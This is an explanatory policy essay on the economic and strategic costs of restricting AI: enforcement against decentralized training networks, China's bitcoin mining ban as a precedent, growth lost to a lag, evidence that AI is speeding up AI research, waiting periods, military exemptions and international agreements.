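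Electricity use reveals large sites but not small ones. A machine with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts, so the Covenant-72B network, spread over up to 20 places, drew around 300 kilowatts in total. A run a thousand times as large would draw about 300 megawatts. Its organizers would have to use some large sites, which a power company would notice, or recruit about 20,000 participants with machines like these.

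Most of the networks also have companies behind them. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the leading start-ups had raised about $145 million from investors by mid-2025. Covenant AI organized the Covenant-72B run, and participants exchanged their updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, an American company. In the Pluralis-8B run, one component controlled which machines could join, and Pluralis ran the services that saved copies of the model. A court order to any of these companies could have disrupted the run that company supported, at least for a while.

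Covenant-72B's participants earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network, and could exchange them for ordinary money on exchanges, many of which governments license. When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, said the promise that no single entity controlled the network was "a lie". The token's price fell 15%, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. If Dare is right, a government could put pressure on whoever controls the network.

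Finally, a government can forbid businesses to use the resulting model, and large companies would mostly obey.

These measures work best against large, well-funded commercial networks. They would do little against a few hundred hobbyists, whose models are unlikely to matter much to the economy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the scholar Milton Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control over such systems. That is a good objection to a plan to stop every small project, but it has less force against a rule aimed at the largest runs, as long as those still need thousands of specialized chips.

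A single government can also act only on the people and companies within its reach. The rest of the network can keep running elsewhere, as bitcoin's did after China banned mining.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Nobody owns the Bitcoin network. Miners run computers that compete to add the next set of transactions to a shared record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. China had about 75% of the world's mining power in September 2019, according to TechSpot's *Bitcoin mining bounces back in China*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* found that China's share was already falling before the main crackdown and stood at 34.3% in June 2021. The authorities closed mines around the country that summer and imposed a blanket ban in September, according to Forkast.

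Measured Bitcoin mining in China fell to zero in July and August 2021. In September it jumped back to 22.3% of the world total, which CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) treated as suspicious, and in January 2022 it was 21.1%.

Both the fall to zero and the sudden recovery are probably misleading. The figures come from mining pools, which group miners together and record where they seem to be. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which published the data in *Bitcoin mining* (2022), thought nobody could have rebuilt so much capacity in a month. More likely, many miners had kept working through the summer while hiding their location, and had become less cautious by September.

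The ban moved a large part of the industry abroad. The American share of the world's mining power rose from 21.8% in June 2021 to 37.8% in January 2022. Kazakhstan's share reached 18.1% in August 2021, but the country then had repeated power cuts and began to crack down on unregistered miners. Total mining power fell by more than half at first, recovered almost completely by December, and set a record in February 2022.

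China's share of mining was lower in January 2022, but the world total had grown, and the Cambridge figures imply that China still had about 40 exahashes a second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses), compared with 41 in June 2021. The June figure already reflects the first weeks of the crackdown, so the ban did reduce mining from its earlier level. But the state had not eliminated it seven months later, even though mining machines use a lot of electricity and the state owns China's main power grids.

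No published study seems to have measured what the ban cost China's economy, but mining revenue gives a rough upper limit. In 2021 the network created about 330,000 new bitcoins, worth some $15 billion at that year's average price. If China had still done 75% of the mining, its miners would have earned less than $12 billion, or under 0.07% of national output, which grew by more than 8% that year. The real loss was smaller, because China's share had already fallen, many miners stayed, and miners had spent much of their revenue on electricity that other customers could use.

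This precedent is a better guide to enforcement than to economic cost. A state can force a scattered activity into hiding and drive much of it abroad, but some will remain if it pays well, and the network will survive elsewhere. China lost little by giving up Bitcoin mining because hardly any other Chinese industry relied on it. Giving up a leading AI model could do more economic damage, since most of the economy could depend on it.

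### The price of a ban

In late 2026, a ban on decentralized AI would have barely reduced a country's competitiveness, because companies could download much better open-weight models for free. The ban might have hurt competitiveness later. Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralized methods could let people train models on private data, such as records from their cars, without sharing the data. A country that banned the methods early would lose the chance to find out whether this works.

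The ban would also have achieved very little, because a model that performs like one from 2023 gives criminals nothing they could not get more easily elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays far behind and defences against misuse improve.

If decentralized models caught up, more companies would use them and a ban would cost more. It would also be harder to enforce, because more people would have a reason to take part and better methods might let them do so with ordinary hardware. If decentralized networks replaced Chinese developers as the main source of cheap, capable models, an American ban might cost about as much as a ban on Chinese open-weight models would have in 2026, roughly $5–30 billion a year, or less than 0.1% of output.

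A state could limit its loss of competitiveness by banning residents from contributing computing power while letting companies use the finished model. It would give up the contributors' earnings and some influence over the project, but its companies could still download the weights. This would not work with a network like the one that trained Pluralis-8B, which is designed so that no participant holds all the weights. The network's members could charge outsiders for access or refuse it.

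The loss of competitiveness could be decisive only if decentralized models were about as good as the best closed ones, and only for a country that had no strong developers of its own and had been cut off by foreign suppliers.

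## Does the answer change if rivals do not restrict or AI progress speeds up?

When China blocked Google, Chinese researchers lost a useful tool but still had laboratories, colleagues and most foreign journals. AI may differ from a search engine because it can do research itself, including research on AI. If each generation of models helps developers build a better one sooner, a country that starts a few months behind could fall farther behind every year. Past restrictions would then be a poor guide to how much competitiveness a country would lose by restricting AI.

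The argument works only if AI is speeding up its own development and the restriction slows that process. How much the resulting lag matters also depends on how fast the economy grows.

### What a lag costs

Suppose a country's output grows continuously at a rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is *e^(gt)* times what it was at the start. A restriction then makes the country trail by *L* years. Its output is now what it would otherwise have been *L* years earlier, or *e^(g(t−L))*. Dividing the second figure by the first gives *e^(−gL)*, so the country is poorer by

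*shortfall = 1 − e^(−gL)*

| Growth rate | Half a year behind | One year behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 14% | 26% | 45% |

If the growth rate *g* and the lag *L* stay constant, the percentage shortfall in output does too. The restricting country's output is lower but grows at the same rate. With very fast growth, the shortfall could still change the country's rank. China's output was about 64% of America's in 2024. If both economies grew at the same rate and only the United States restricted AI, the United States would lose first place once *e^(−gL)* fell below 0.64. At 3% growth, that would require a lag of about 15 years behind its unrestricted path. At 30% growth, 18 months would be enough.

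At today's growth rates, the formula overstates the loss because it treats all economic growth as delayed, including growth that doesn't come from AI. If AI contributes one percentage point of the 3% annual growth, a half-year delay lowers output by about 0.5%.

A restriction that lowers *g* itself does more harm in the long run. Suppose the restriction cuts an economy's growth from 30% to 25%. In six years the country makes only five years' worth of progress, so its lag grows by two months every year. The shortfall is 5% after one year, 22% after five and 39% after ten, and the United States would lose first place after about nine years.

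No large economy at the technological frontier has ever grown anywhere near 30% a year. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who expect very capable AI soon also expect it to take a long time to transform the physical world. An AI system might design a better battery in a day, but somebody would still have to build the factory. If the physical world does change slowly, *g* could stay close to 3% for years after AI research had sped up.

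### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most detailed evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up comes from METR, which evaluates AI models and had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

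Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result may also be partly specific to Anthropic, since the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models get better partly because developers train them with more computing power. If that grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple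 model where the two matter equally,

*speed of research = √(work × experiments)*

With the same number of experiments, doubling the speed of AI progress takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that AI has multiplied the researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

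Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound rapidly and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. The same model also gives a reason to doubt this, because if ten times as much work only doubled progress, the next doubling will need another large increase in work, and AI has to keep supplying such increases faster than the problems get harder.

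The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's results to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group now expects AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. That surprise is a good reason both to take the acceleration seriously and to distrust precise dates from the group's model.

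OpenAI's figures are more mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

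If research consisted only of these tasks and AI did its 46% instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%. The work would take 54% as long, so research would go about 1.85 times as fast. The real gain is smaller if people have to find and repair the agents' failures, but it could be larger if AI also speeds up the tasks it can't finish alone.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

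The safety report is better evidence than the interview because it is about a defined question, while the interview's phrase "a major factor" could mean many things. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them. Together, the companies' reports make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research in at least one leading developer. They don't show how long this will last or whether it will raise economic growth.

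Even a modest acceleration in AI progress means that a lag of the same number of months is a larger gap in capability. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, open models were roughly four to seven months behind closed ones. If the leaders progress twice as fast and everyone else stays four months behind, the gap equals eight months of progress at the old pace. If only the leaders speed up, the lag in months grows too.

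### Which restrictions would slow AI research?

Anthropic announced two restrictions on itself in November 2026. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic loses very little because its other research continues during the delay.

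The shorter restriction has a much larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would still have the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, but the wait would apply to every new AI model, so the delays would add up.

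The model that produced these results has recently been badly wrong, but it is probably right that the delay from a single interruption to one stage of the work nearly disappears, while a much shorter delay grows if it recurs in every generation. Anyone who argues that a small restriction on AI will cause a growing delay therefore has to show that it affects the research process repeatedly.

A ban on foreign open-weight models would mostly not slow research at leading American developers, which use their own models for it and would continue to do so without Qwen. A ban on publishing weights would not stop a developer's own researchers from using them either. Universities and start-ups would lose out, since they would have to use closed models whose internals they can't study. China has more to lose from a publication ban than the United States, because Chinese developers build on one another's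 published work.

Losing advanced chips would affect AI research much more directly. In Cotra's simple model, suppose a country loses half of its computing power. If people do the research, only the number of experiments falls by half, and research slows to √0.5, or 71%, of its old speed. If AI does the research, the amount of research work also falls by half, because the AI runs on chips too, and research slows to 50%. The chip controls could therefore hurt Chinese developers more in the next few years than they did up to 2026, if AI takes over most of the research.

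### Being first or using AI widely

A separate dispute is whether a lag in research would decide a country's standing. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, describes two possible futures. In one, a few leading developers pull far ahead, which could give the United States great leverage over other countries. In the other, open models stay good enough for most purposes, and many countries have less reason to care who is in front.

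Lifland quotes Amodei as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei (2026) nonetheless wants to slow down, and one reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through their whole economy, more than by inventing it first or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools in one industry after another. It had trained many ordinary engineers who could do this. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United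 States, but the United States adopted computers more widely and stayed ahead.

Ding's argument rests on three industrial revolutions, a small sample in which technologies took decades to spread. A country that was a few years late with machine tools could buy or copy them, but a developer whose AI was rapidly improving itself might keep its best models private, and rivals could not adopt them. The argument is stronger if AI spreads like earlier technologies, as it roughly did up to late 2026, when anyone could download a model a few months behind the best.

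The two views imply very different costs for the same restriction:

| Restriction | If being first decides | If wide adoption decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign open-weight models | Small, because leading developers use their own | Larger, because some firms pay more or use AI less |
| Ban on publishing weights | Small, and secrecy may help | Small at home while firms can get other models |
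| Waiting periods for leading developers | Large if rivals do not wait | Small, because existing models stay on sale |
| Loss of advanced chips | Large | Large, because serving users takes chips too |

Opponents of restrictions sometimes use both arguments at once. But someone who opposes a ban on Qwen because America must win the race to superintelligence is relying on the view under which the ban matters least. Someone who opposes waiting periods because AI must reach every small business is likewise relying on the view under which waiting periods matter least.

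Open-weight models matter more on Ding's view, but that alone does not make the loss from a ban decisive. Suppose wide use of AI adds two percentage points to growth every year, and a ban on open models cuts that contribution by a tenth. Annual growth would be 0.2 points lower, and after twenty years the economy would be about 4% smaller than without the ban. The one-tenth cut is only a guess, and cheap closed models would reduce the loss.

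### Armed forces

A government can exempt its armed forces from a civilian ban. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could keep running an open-weight model that civilians may not use, and a developer barred from publishing its weights could still give them to the defence ministry under contract. A civilian restriction therefore need not immediately leave soldiers with worse AI.

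The harm could come later, through the companies and people that armed forces depend on. Since 2022 Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink and cheap drones, which companies had developed for civilians. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe compared AI with electricity, which changed armies slowly and helped most those with a strong civilian industry behind them. By that reasoning, a ban would eventually weaken a country's military if it seriously weakened the country's AI companies, but not if it only made Airbnb switch models.

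Restrictions on people could hurt a military more than restrictions on models. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. At the leading laboratories, as many as 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. If the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using those models for years, some of them would probably have left, and the Pentagon could not have fixed that with an exemption.

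An exemption for soldiers also does not help the civilian targets that an enemy might attack. A hospital or power company is more exposed if it is not allowed to use the best available model to find its own weaknesses. A sensible exemption would include the security teams that protect them.

According to Dafoe's theory of competition between societies, automated AI research could leave states little freedom to hold back if it gave a military advantage that rivals couldn't copy in time. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for an AI that matched the best researchers, and maybe the weights as well. If so, American developers would gain less from rushing to build it first, because their lead would not last long.

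### If rivals restrict too

Rivals already restrict AI, though mostly in ways that do not slow research. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite China's registration rules for public AI services as evidence against the claim that only the West regulates AI. But those rules exempt research, so they do not address the fear that a Chinese laboratory will automate AI research first. In August 2026 the European Union gained the power to enforce rules that require developers of the most powerful models to assess risks, test their models and report serious incidents. The United States had a voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review before release.

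If a country slows its leading developers and its rivals don't slow theirs, its lead shrinks. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would set developers back about four months, which might be most of the American lead over China. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down somewhat if those models came later. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an agreement with China. If talks failed, the United States should develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China.

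If two rivals accept the same lag, each country's output is multiplied by *e^(−gL)*, so the ratio between them stays the same. At 30% growth and a lag of half a year, each loses 14% of its output. A country that secretly ignored the agreement would end up about 16% larger relative to its rival than if it had complied, so each has a reason to cheat. An agreement therefore reduces the competitive loss only if each side can tell whether the other is complying.

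Some restrictions are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published its weights, and a very large training run needs chips and electricity that are hard to hide. A waiting period would be much harder to check, because a company could break it by letting its researchers use a model on its own computers.

Equal rules would affect the two countries differently. A joint ban on publishing weights would hurt Chinese developers more, because they are so short of chips, and China would probably ask for something in return, such as more chips.

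In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition puts companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development jointly, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Governments had agreed to very little by early December. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A country that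 restricts its own developers therefore gets no assurance from the Paris Call that its main rivals will do the same.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The appeal is not binding. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI could match the best human AI researchers before that deadline.
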